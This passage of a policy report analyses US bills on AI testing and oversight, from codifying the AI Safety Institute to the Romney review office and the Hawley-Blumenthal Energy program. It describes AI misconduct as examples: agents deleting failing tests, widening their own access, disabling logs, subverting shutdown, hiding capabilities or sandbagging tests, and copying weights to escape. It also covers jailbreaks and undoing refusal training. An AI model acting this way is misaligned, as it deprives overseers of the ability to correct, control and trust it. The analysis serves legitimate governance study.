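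The companies had little to lose, since they would get government expertise and a say in the standards without any new duty. Safety groups probably saw a permanent institute as something Congress could strengthen later. The sponsors presented the Senate bill as a way to keep America ahead in AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, welcomed its order for a federal study of regulations that held AI back. The Future of Life Institute wanted the study to look for gaps in regulation as well.

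The Senate committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 31, 2024, with several additions that the sponsors had not proposed in April. The Future of Life Institute's comparison attributes the most contentious addition to Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican. It would have required the president, within seven days of the bill becoming law, to ban federal AI policies that encouraged any of 13 ideas about race, sex and bias. Some were broad statements, such as the claim that the United States is fundamentally racist. Others concerned ordinary technical practice, and federal guidance could no longer have recommended that developers check before release whether a system harms one racial group more than another.

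This ban would have covered the institute's own guidance. The Future of Life Institute called the provision "problematic" because it could keep agencies from doing valuable research. Democrats who cared about discrimination might have hesitated to vote for it, but Cantwell kept it in the bill she sent to the full Senate.

Another Cruz amendment covered temporary fellows and contractors, whom agencies use to fill gaps in expertise. Each fellow would have had to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental functions, and inspectors general would have audited the arrangements every year, including who paid the fellows. Congress has good reason to ask who pays people working inside an AI agency. The Future of Life Institute worried that the rules would discourage researchers whom a technical program needs.

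The same group objected to an amendment by Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, that kept China out of the bill's international alliances until it met its trade commitments. The group thought officials should be able to hold technical talks with China on critical safety issues. It supported Young's amendment creating a nonprofit foundation to raise money for NIST, but wanted safeguards against corporate donors steering the institute's work.

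The House Science Committee took up Obernolte and Lieu's bill on September 11, 2024, two days after its introduction. The committee approved nine bills by voice vote that day, and this was the only one to cause dissent, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024). Lofgren, one of the bill's sponsors, supported the policy but said the bill "significantly underfunds" NIST's work and that changing the institute's name could cause confusion at home and abroad.

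Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the $10 million figure, arguing that Britain and Canada were spending far more on their institutes. Lucas replied that the amount matched the previous year's and that he did not want to "hand over a blank check". Stevens withdrew the amendment after a discussion. On the same day, the committee authorized $430 million a year for a shared computing resource for AI researchers, 43 times as much as for the center.

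The committee approved the House bill "as amended", according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*. The American Institute of Physics' bill page, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, lists no action after that vote. Cantwell formally reported the Senate bill on December 18, with 16 days of the Congress left. Both bills lapsed without a floor vote in either chamber. They had bipartisan sponsors and industry support, and neither would have granted power over companies, so strong regulatory powers cannot fully explain why AI bills failed in this period. Romney's group had also planned to use AISI, but only as an adviser to its proposed review office.

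### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the kind of change that codification was meant to guard against. According to MeriTalk, officials said the new name reflected a shift toward innovation and standards. The center kept testing models, and later that year it published a comparison of systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Obernolte said in 2026 that the body had performed "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

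So the change was smaller than the loss of the word "safety" might suggest, but the administration made it without a vote in Congress. The Senate bill would have set the name and a minimum list of functions in law. The House bill would have given officials more freedom, because it listed what the center's activities "may include". Neither bill could have guaranteed that a skeptical administration would put much effort into safety.

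The administration came to support codification too. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Obernolte at the early 2026 hearing that it was an "important part of the larger AI agenda". Kratsios wanted the center to focus on technical standards, which he considered NIST's strength. Obernolte emphasized its evaluations more, because other regulators could use the methods in their own industries.

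Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026, with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three other members. It would change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep the initials. At the markup a week later, the House Science Committee adopted a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), and then approved the bill 29–0, according to the committee.

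The replacement text is more specific about security than the 2024 House bill. Companies could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations of their systems, covering risks to national and economic security such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The center would also work on protecting models from theft and tampering, and compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. It could send its assessments directly to the National Security Council.

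The director would have 180 days to define the covered systems by their characteristics and capabilities, and could update the definition later. The text sets no compute threshold. This flexibility carries less risk than it would in a licensing law, because no company has to do anything when its model meets the definition.

Information that a company provides would be exempt from public records requests, as in the 2024 Senate bill, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities, as in the 2024 House bill. The center would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, presented this as a merit, stressing NIST's "nonregulatory role" in his statement *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*.

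Two Democratic amendments brought the bill closer to covering loss of control over AI. George Whitesides of California offered an *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) that added "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" to the risks the center would evaluate. If AI systems can improve their successors with little human help, capabilities may advance faster than people can check them, and any fault in the first system may carry over to the next. None of the risk lists in the 2024 bills mentioned this. However, the center would evaluate this risk only "as considered practicable and appropriate", and would still need a company's agreement to do so.

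In an amendment of the same title, Bill Foster of Illinois added support for standards for testing systems that take "self-directed actions in service of a goal specified by the user". This describes the runaway agent quite well, since the agent copies itself to finish the job it was given. Standards could help developers test whether an agent stays within its permissions, but would not require them to run those tests or fix the problems they find.

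The committee put off settling the center's resources. The bill authorizes $20 million a year and limits the special technical posts to 15, the same number as in 2024. Obernolte called the money "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also proposed removing the limit on special hires, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures. Babin favored more money and promised to work on the amount. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, so even $20 million would allow the budget to double, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The center would expire five years after the bill became law.

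Other members have pursued codification through separate bills in the same Congress. S. 3952 has nearly the same official title as the 2024 Senate bill, and H.R. 8516, a broader House bill, contains a subtitle on CAISI. Obernolte has also included codification in a draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would override many state AI laws. *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a page on the bill tracker PolicyRisk, still listed H.R. 9363 as in committee in late August 2026, and the House does not appear to have voted on it by early December. Unless H.R. 9363 passes before this Congress ends, CAISI will still depend on whichever administration is in office.

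## 2024: the Romney-led bill for a review office in Commerce

While two committees worked to make the AI Safety Institute permanent without giving it power over companies, another group of senators wanted officials to be able to stop a dangerous release. On April 16, 2024, four of them, Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine), sent a proposal to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) would have required developers of the most advanced models to guard against AI that helps people make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

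### The April 2024 framework

The senators chose these four risks because they were worried mainly about terrorists and hostile governments. They acknowledged in their letter that a determined person could already find much of the necessary information online, but thought the danger grew once a single tool had gathered it and could answer simple questions from people with no expertise. In one study they cited, a researcher got a language model to explain how to build a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material. They also mentioned disinformation, fraud, bias and threats to jobs, and offered the framework as an addition to proposals on those subjects.

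The plan drew on a September 2023 hearing that Romney held with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Romney said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful and doubted that senators could work out the technical safeguards themselves (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). He said the head of a company facing such threats would first put someone in charge, and he asked the witnesses who that should be.

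Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation and a former White House official, answered that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, with the Transportation Department covering self-driving cars and the health department covering medical AI. But if someone were about to release an AI that would predictably kill millions, he said, "there is no part of government that has clear authorities and responsibility". He wanted a body that could refuse permission, much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves rocket launches only if the rocket points away from people's houses.

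The framework would have applied at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have had to report big purchases and check who their customers were. Developers would have had to notify the government before they began training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would also have needed a license before release. A low-risk model might have been licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might have been licensed only for vetted customers or a limited part of the public.

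The senators did not settle who would run this system. They listed four options.

| Possible home | The senators' reason |
|---|---|
| A new interagency body | It could draw on specialists across government and keep the agencies coordinated, on the model of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks |
| The Commerce Department | It could use NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls |
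| The Energy Department | It knows high-performance computing, oversees the national laboratories and has long handled classified information |
| A new agency | The risks are new and do not fit neatly within any existing agency's responsibilities |

The senators asked for comments by May 17, according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. A bipartisan Senate report that spring largely did not address AI's threat to humanity, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Romney told Roll Call that he still wanted restrictions on actions that could have "existential, or health, or other serious consequences".

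### Which models and companies the bill covered

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Hassan introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would place the review office in the Commerce Department. It added radiological threats to those covered, dropped the notice before training, and replaced the license with a power to prohibit a release.

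The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, people in the United States could use it, and it was either general-purpose or built specifically for CBRN or cyber work, such as designing proteins or finding software flaws. The bill would have applied to foreign developers who offered such models to Americans. It did not cover specialized biology models trained below the computing threshold, even if they were dangerous.

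The condition that a model be "accessible to users in the United States" conflicts with the duty to test it before release. Taken literally, the condition excludes a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, so the duty would never begin. Officials would presumably have applied the condition to models that a developer planned to offer to Americans, but a company could still have argued that the bill did not cover a model it built only for its own staff.

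The bill's broad definition of a developer included anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. A small firm that adapted a very large open model could have owed the same duties as the company that built it. That fits poorly with the sponsors' statement in the bill that new requirements should "not bar new entrants".

Only Congress could have changed the compute threshold. The Commerce secretary would have recommended any changes at least every two years, based on how far models could pose CBRN or cyber risks. In its comments on the framework, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people, had asked that the regulator be able to update the threshold quickly. MIRI estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight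 months.

### The office and its staff

Commerce would have had 180 days to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. Its head, an under secretary nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would have needed experience in national security but not in AI. The staff would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

Eight other parts of government, including the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and NIST, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. This arrangement also drew on the interagency option. Borrowed staff may lack relevant expertise, however. Gregory Allen, who had worked at the Pentagon's AI center, told the 2023 hearing that the military personnel sent there might or might not have known anything about AI.

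The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, compared with 15 technical experts under that year's House bill on the AI Safety Institute. The bill authorized $50 million, five times as much as the House bill, and set no date for the office to close. The institute would have had only a supporting role, since the bill allowed but did not require NIST to use it to offer the office and developers advice and technical help.

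The bill gave the office one year from enactment to write standards for red-teaming and for checking customers, design the test that developers would run, and issue its regulations. If Commerce took the full 180 days to open the office, about six months would remain for this work, and the office might start without a Senate-confirmed head. Dewey Murdick, then director of CSET, had warned at the 2023 hearing that a new organization with a lot of money easily makes mistakes, and he suggested expanding its budget in stages.

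### The developer's test and the office's review

The sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. The review office would design the test, and the developer would run it on its own model and send in the results.

The test had to show whether the model's outputs increased CBRN or cyber risks above a "baseline risk", which the bill defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. RAND was already running an experiment like this in 2023. Alstott told the senators that the experiment compared how quickly teams with and without AI models could design a biological weapon.

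Suppose 5 of 100 novices can produce a workable plan with a search engine and older AI models, and 15 of 100 can with a new frontier model. The new model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. The bill left the under secretary to decide how large an increase was acceptable and whether the developer's safeguards had reduced it enough.

The baseline excluded all covered models, so a developer could not have defended its model by showing that a rival's covered model was just as dangerous. But the baseline included models below the compute threshold, which improve every year. If one of these smaller models could already help 15 of 100 novices, the new model would have added nothing, and the office would have had little reason to object to it, even though the public would still face the same danger from the smaller model, which the bill did not cover.

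After receiving a developer's notice and results, the office could have chosen whether to start a review. Reviewers would have scored the results against a standard rubric and judged whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs. They could have demanded any other materials they considered necessary. If they found "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, the under secretary could have prohibited the release, with an explanation and technical feedback.

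The bill does not expressly let officials test a model themselves, although the under secretary might have argued that "additional materials" included access to the model. MIRI had asked for compulsory outside audits, arguing that AI labs should not be "grading their own homework". A common test would have made it harder for a company to pass off a superficial check as a serious one, a problem that Blumenthal had raised in 2023. But a developer could still have got a more reassuring result by trying less hard, because finding out what a model can do takes skill and persistence.

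Open models would have been a particular difficulty because, as MIRI pointed out, anyone with a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. MIRI recommended that developers and officials treat a model with public weights as if it had never had that training. The under secretary could have designed the test this way, but the bill did not require it. The bill also left out the framework's tiers, which had offered an option between open release and no release. A company that wanted to limit a risky model to vetted customers would have had to propose that itself.

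### How long a review could take

The table shows the longest time the bill allowed for each step if a company lost its first review, asked for another, lost again and appealed to the Commerce secretary.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First review, starting when the office accepts the company's notice | 90 | 90 |
| Notice of the prohibition | 5 | 95 |
| Second review, starting when the office receives the request | 90 | 185 |
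| Notice of the result | 5 | 190 |
| Appeal to the secretary | 90 | 280 |

A company whose notice the office accepted on March 1 might learn of a prohibition on June 4 and, after a second review and an appeal, get the secretary's final answer on December 6. This assumes that it files each request on the day it hears the previous result, which is unlikely if it has to repair the model first. The process could also take longer because the bill set no deadline for accepting a notice. The bill did not require a second review before an appeal, so a company that appealed immediately would have had its answer 185 days after the office accepted its notice.

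The bill required a developer to evaluate its model before release and to notify the office, and it barred anyone from releasing a model that the office had prohibited. It did not expressly forbid a release during the review. If a developer had published a model's weights at that stage, a later prohibition would have come too late to recover them.

Commerce might have closed this gap by regulation. The bill let the secretary set timelines for the developers' duties, so the department could have required them to give notice 95 days before release. That rule would have been easy to write, but it was important enough to belong in the statute, where a later secretary could not remove it.

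The sponsors advertised "a presumption of approval" and compared the reviews to those of CFIUS. The bill does not contain the phrase, but its procedure would have had much the same effect. A company would not have needed a certificate to release its model, and the office would have lost its power to prohibit the release if it did not notify the company within five days of finishing the review. On this point the bill was less strict than the sponsors' April framework, under which a developer could not release anything until it had a license.

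### Penalties

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The under secretary would have had to fine anyone who broke any other part of the law or its regulations up to $1 million a day. The attorney general could also have gone to court to enforce the bill's requirements.

The prison term applied only to defying a ban. The office could ban a model only after a review, and a first review could begin only after the developer gave notice. A developer that released its model without giving notice would therefore have risked the daily fines and a court order, but its executives would not have risked prison under this bill. Oddly, a company that cooperated and then defied a ban would have faced the harsher penalty.

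### Data centers, chips and cloud services

The bill would have required owners of the largest data centers to report each center's location and owner. It covered centers that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second and had the fast internal connections needed to train a covered model.

That threshold was surprisingly high. A center exactly at the limit could reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at full speed. The 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips in the earlier calculation, which could do the same in about six months, have roughly one sixteenth of the capacity that would have required reporting. A developer could therefore have trained a covered model in a center that nobody had to report. The developer had no duty to announce the training either, so the office might have learned about the model only when the developer was ready to release it.

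The bill would have required sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing to record each foreign customer's name, true owners and where they would use the product, and to report any customer who might endanger national security. This duty had no minimum size, so it could have applied to a small cloud company with no connection to AI, even though the sponsors described their bill as limited to frontier models.

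A foreign buyer could also have avoided the checks fairly easily by setting up an American company and buying through it, because the bill counted any entity organized under American law as a United States person.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would also have developed or selected cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights, which developers would have had to meet. The bill set no deadline for those standards.

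### What the office could not test for

Two clauses limited the office to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and cyber risks. The required red-teaming standards "shall only address methods to mitigate" those risks, and the under secretary could not require developers to use the evaluation to test for any others.

The sponsors applied the same limit to their definition of red-teaming. The definition used the House bill's broad phrase about "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" but limited testing to CBRN and cyber risks. Officials could probably have tested whether a model can hack into computers by itself, since that is a cyber risk, but they could not have required a general test of whether it deceives its developers or obeys them when nobody is checking.

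The bill's only provision for other risks was a study. Within three years of the bill becoming law, and at least every two years after that, the under secretary would have reported to Congress on "unforeseen challenges and new risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence". The under secretary could have used the report to discuss loss of control, although that risk was no longer unforeseen by 2024, since Bengio and Russell had described it to senators a year earlier. The study would not have given the office any new power. If it had found that developers were losing control of their models, Congress would have had to pass another law before the office could require tests for that risk.

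Some supporters, however, presented the bill as broader than this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had also backed the House bill, called it a safeguard against "the misuse and misalignment of powerful frontier AI models" (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The word does not appear in the bill, and the sponsors wrote about "misuse by foreign adversaries" in their announcement. The bill guards against misalignment only in a limited sense, because better security for model weights also makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) described the scope more accurately, as misuse in weapons of mass destruction or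 automated cyberattacks.

### The argument over a narrow scope

The sponsors defended the limit partly on economic grounds. They wanted to control the worst dangers while keeping American developers ahead of foreign rivals, and they thought a short list of risks and a high compute threshold would spare most companies from regulation. Alstott's testimony offered another reason. If existing agencies can handle most harms from AI, Congress needs a new regulator only for the few that no agency covers, and weapons that could kill millions are an obvious place to start.

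A closed list also limits how officials can use a strong power. At the 2023 hearing, Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, said that "bureaucratic flexibility" made the hair on the back of his neck stand up. An office that could block a release over any risk it considered serious might have ended up in disputes about bias or misinformation, and many members would have refused to create it. A ban on a commercial product should also rest on evidence, and CBRN risks are somewhat easier to test for. The government already employs specialists in these weapons, who know which steps are hard and can judge whether a model's help would matter. MIRI, which wanted a wider bill, conceded that testing for dangerous autonomous behavior was a "much harder challenge".

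However, the difference in difficulty was one of degree. Alstott told the same hearing that the science of assessing powerful AI for dangerous capabilities in general was still in its infancy. The bill also never defined "cyber risks", so its list was broader than it looks and the under secretary would have had a good deal of discretion. A model that writes good software can usually help an attacker too, so almost every new frontier model might have raised the cyber risk above the baseline.

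In May 2024, MIRI mainly recommended requiring developers to evaluate their models for "risks from model autonomy". Its examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to obtain resources, copies its own weights elsewhere or manipulates the people operating it. Because these things can happen during training or internal use, MIRI wanted tests during development as well as before release, and security measures to prevent models from escaping as well as being stolen. It accepted that the tests needed much more research, but thought this was a reason to begin early.

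Alstott had similarly called in 2023 for independent assessments before training, at intervals during it and just before release. Hassan had warned at that hearing about powerful systems that "might behave in unintended ways", such as future AI running critical infrastructure. She wanted research into AI that was safe by design and into hardware that would run only safe systems. The bill she cosponsored included none of this. Its red-teaming standards applied during development and training, but only for the listed risks.

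Other critics doubted that even the listed risks justified a review office. Murdick argued that people seeking to make dangerous pathogens already faced very few barriers to information. He thought measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA probably deserved higher priority. Alstott disagreed, arguing that information had been the last barrier to making a pandemic weapon. A nuclear bomb requires rare material, he said, whereas "all of our cells are the factories for a pandemic". Congress could adopt both a review office and DNA screening, and Alstott recommended screening as well. But Murdick's point suggests that a law aimed at pandemics should not rely on AI developers alone, and S. 5616 contained nothing about DNA.

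A more general objection is that the law should regulate uses of AI instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this view, which would leave developers free to experiment without licenses or elaborate technical standards. Regulating uses works better for a bank's lending software than for a deliberately caused pandemic, where the harmful use is already a crime and punishing it afterwards helps very little. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Such a law would not need to define which models it covers by whether Americans can use them, and it could more easily cover what happens inside a company before a model is released.

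On balance, the sponsors had good reason to let the office block releases only over risks that officials had some chance of measuring. The ban on other tests is much harder to defend. Congress could have let the office require tests for autonomous replication or deception and report the results, without letting it block a model because of them. Developers would have had some extra work, but officials would have started to gather evidence on those risks, and the lack of such evidence was the main argument for leaving them out.

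### No vote and no reintroduction

The senators introduced the bill with 15 days of the Congress left, so it had no realistic chance of passing. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee the same day, and Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists no later action. The bill never had a hearing or a markup, and it lapsed on January 3, 2025.

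Romney called the bill "a starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming Trump administration, and the Center for AI Policy urged the next Congress to use it as a blueprint. But Romney, its main author, retired from the Senate on the day the bill lapsed. Reed, Moran, King and Hassan stayed in the Senate, but none of them appears to have reintroduced it by December 2026.

The idea of letting officials block a model later returned to the Senate in a different bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a draft in September 2026 that would allow officials to stop the release of unsafe models.

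## 2025: the bill to place AI evaluation at the Department of Energy

On September 29, 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a testing program at the Department of Energy. Loss of control comes first among the risks the program would study, but the department could not forbid a release because a model did badly in testing. Romney's group, by contrast, wanted officials to be able to stop a release but barred them from requiring tests for loss of control.

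### What changed after 2023

Hawley was the lead sponsor because Republicans now controlled the Senate. Two years earlier he had warned that industry usually captures agencies, but the bill would give a federal department new powers. He may have found an existing department easier to accept than a new agency, though he did not give that as a reason.

The bill is narrower than the 2023 licensing framework. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not apply to a small company selling face-matching software. It also drops the framework's license, incident reports and public database of models. Hawley pursued the right to sue through other bills, including the AI LEAD Act, which he and Durbin introduced the same week. That act would treat AI systems as products for liability purposes.

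The senators' earlier framework had not mentioned loss of control, but the bill defines it at length. Their public statements gave little hint of this, perhaps because jobs and civil liberties were easier to explain to voters. Hawley spoke of national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal of threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported that a memo about the bill did mention loss of control.

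### Why the Energy Department

Neither senator explained the choice of department in those statements. The case for the Department of Energy rests mostly on its existing resources. It oversees 17 national laboratories, which employ more than 40,000 people, and runs classified computing for the nuclear weapons program. Senators had cited these resources in 2024 in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a separate bill to promote the department's own use of AI. That bill defined alignment as research that aims "to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions".

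The department could test a large model on its own supercomputers instead of renting them from a company that might have an interest in the result. Staff with security clearances could compare a model's answers on nuclear weapons with information that no university evaluator may see. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, later supported stronger testing at Energy for "strategic risks" in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The department's advantages matter most for weapons-related tests. Testing whether an agent obeys a shutdown command requires good engineers and a realistic setting, but may not require nuclear secrets.

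The strongest alternative to the Department of Energy was CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of AI, argued that CAISI was "a far more natural home" because it already worked with both the AI companies and the national laboratories. The paper was about a broad draft bill by Senator Blackburn, which copied in the Energy program and also authorized CAISI. The objection applies to S. 2938 as well, since that bill does not mention CAISI or specify how the two departments should divide the work. The 2024 Senate bill on the AI Safety Institute handled this better through its joint program.

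Secrecy is another concern. Trahan, the Democratic co-author of a rival House bill, wanted AI safety at Commerce, "out in the open where the public can see it", according to Roll Call. Under S. 2938, the department would report test results to the company and send its conclusions to Congress, but it would not have to publish anything, even though Blumenthal promised that the program would inform the public.

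Some also doubt how well the department supervises its laboratories, most of which are run by contractors. In a November 2026 letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to examine a loosening of laboratory rules, citing a "history of contractor oversight challenges". The letter did not concern AI, but the same laboratories would probably do much of the testing.

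### Taking part, not passing

The bill applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a model above the compute threshold for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Taking steps to start a training run also counts. Each developer would have to participate in the program and give the department whatever it needed to run it. Officials could ask for the model's code, training data, weights and design details, as well as its "interface engine", which is probably a slip for inference engine, the software that runs a trained model.

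The bill forbids a developer to deploy its model "unless that person is in compliance" with the two duties. Deploying means releasing the model, selling it or otherwise giving anyone outside the company access to it. The condition applies to the developer's conduct, and the bill sets no safety standard for the model to meet.

Under the bill, a company that gives the department everything it asks for could release its model even if testers defeat the safeguards in nine attempts out of ten. The department would report this result and recommend better safeguards, but the company could ignore the advice. A company that refuses to share its training data would be barred from releasing its model, even if the model is harmless.

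On the four-step scale of powers, the bill belongs at compulsory testing, one step below a power to block, but several press accounts wrongly described it as requiring approval. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said that a model would have to meet "required safety criteria" and that fines would apply while it ran without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the duty correctly but then referred to "pre-market approvals". FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* was more accurate, though it said the AI product had to comply, when the duty falls on the developer.

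Dean Ball, who had co-written the proposal to regulate AI developers as companies, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. That is an exaggeration, but the department might have more influence than its formal powers suggest. The bill does not define participation or set a deadline for finishing a test. Officials could insist that participation lasts until the tests end, and could keep asking for more material. Romney's bill gave reviewers 90 days and let companies appeal, but S. 2938 does neither. A court would probably not let the department effectively ban a model through delay, but a company with a launch date might rather fix its model than go to court.

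The wording could also help a developer that wanted to release a model quickly. The program must "offer" testing, so a company might argue that it had complied once it had signed up and answered every request, and release its model before the tests began. Congress could solve both problems by listing the steps that count as participation and giving the department a fixed period to complete them.

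Developers' duty to participate would begin when the bill became law, but the department would have 90 days to create the program. Under a literal reading, no developer could comply during those 90 days, so none could lawfully release a model above the threshold. The bill also has no exemption for models already on the market. Officials would presumably wait until the program existed before enforcing the duty, though the bill doesn't require them to wait.

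### The size of the fines

Under S. 2938, a developer that broke either rule would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Romney's bill, S. 5616, set $1 million a day as the maximum. It also included a prison term, which S. 2938 does not.

The minimum fine of $1 million a day seems unlikely to hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update wrote that the fines would. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum would be less than 2 percent of its revenue. The fines would deter such a company only if it expected a court to go well above the minimum, and the bill gives no guidance on when a court should.

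The minimum fine of $1 million a day could ruin a small company. A startup that substantially modified a very large open model would become a covered developer, and if it failed to take part, nobody could reduce the fine below that minimum to account for its size or an honest mistake.

### What counts as a loss of control

The program would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". This term covers loss-of-control scenarios, scheming behavior, threats to critical infrastructure, and the risk that a U.S. adversary will turn a model into a weapon. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Read literally, that phrase requires damage to all three. An attempt at any of these incidents also counts.

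The bill lists seven kinds of behavior by an AI system, any one of which counts as a loss-of-control scenario. The table pairs each with a minor case that seems to fit the bill's wording.

| Behavior in the bill | A minor case |
|---|---|
| Acts contrary to its instructions or programming | An operator asks for 200 words and gets 300 |
| Deviates from rules that its designers or operators set | A customer service chatbot offers a discount that the store forbids |
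| Changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorization | A coding agent edits a settings file to give itself access to one more folder |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | A homework helper answers a question about taxes |
| Pursues goals other than the intended ones | A programming model deletes a failing test instead of fixing the error |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown | An agent turns off a log that was slowing it down |
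| Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | None, because the clause requires serious harm |

The first clause alone covers almost every AI model, since all of them sometimes fail to follow instructions. It even covers some good behavior, such as refusing an operator's order to design a nerve agent. A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" in the last clause implies that all seven kinds of behavior must be harmful to humanity. That reading would make the definition sensible, but the drafters could have stated that requirement explicitly.

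The definition also makes loss of control hard to distinguish from misuse. When the would-be poisoner tricks a chatbot into helping him, the chatbot breaks its developer's rules, which fits the second clause. The weaponization clause might not cover him, because it concerns foreign adversaries, terrorist organizations and other adversaries of the government, and he may have no political aims.

The definition mostly leaves out whether anyone can correct the system, which only the clause on oversight and shutdown addresses directly. An agent that has copied itself to unknown servers is harder to correct than a model that writes 100 words too many.

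The bill's broad definition of loss of control matters less than it would in a licensing law, because the bill does not penalize a company when its model causes an incident. The main danger is that the definition would give Congress useless data. If every departure from instructions counts, the likelihood of a loss of control is close to 100 percent for every model. The department would have to grade incidents by severity and by how easily people could stop them. It could do that without an amendment, but Congress should not copy this definition into a later law that bans or punishes loss of control.

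The definition of scheming behavior is better. It covers an AI system that deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or by trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills would qualify. Deceiving an ordinary user would not count unless the user was also the system's operator. Unlike Romney's bill, S. 2938 requires the program to measure such deception.

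The bill defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains.
- It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, with grave risks to humanity.

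The second condition sets a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Colson uses the word for systems that "drastically exceed" human abilities in every respect. Under the bill, a system could qualify even if it were no better than people at most tasks, and many researchers would call such a system artificial general intelligence. With the lower bar, Congress would get an earlier warning, and the bill's most controversial task would also come sooner.

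### The program's work

The department would run standardized and classified tests. Its red teams would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) they expected in the real world. Energy officials could demand a model's weights and test it themselves, a stronger arrangement than the "take-home test" in Romney's bill, in which developers would have tested their own models.

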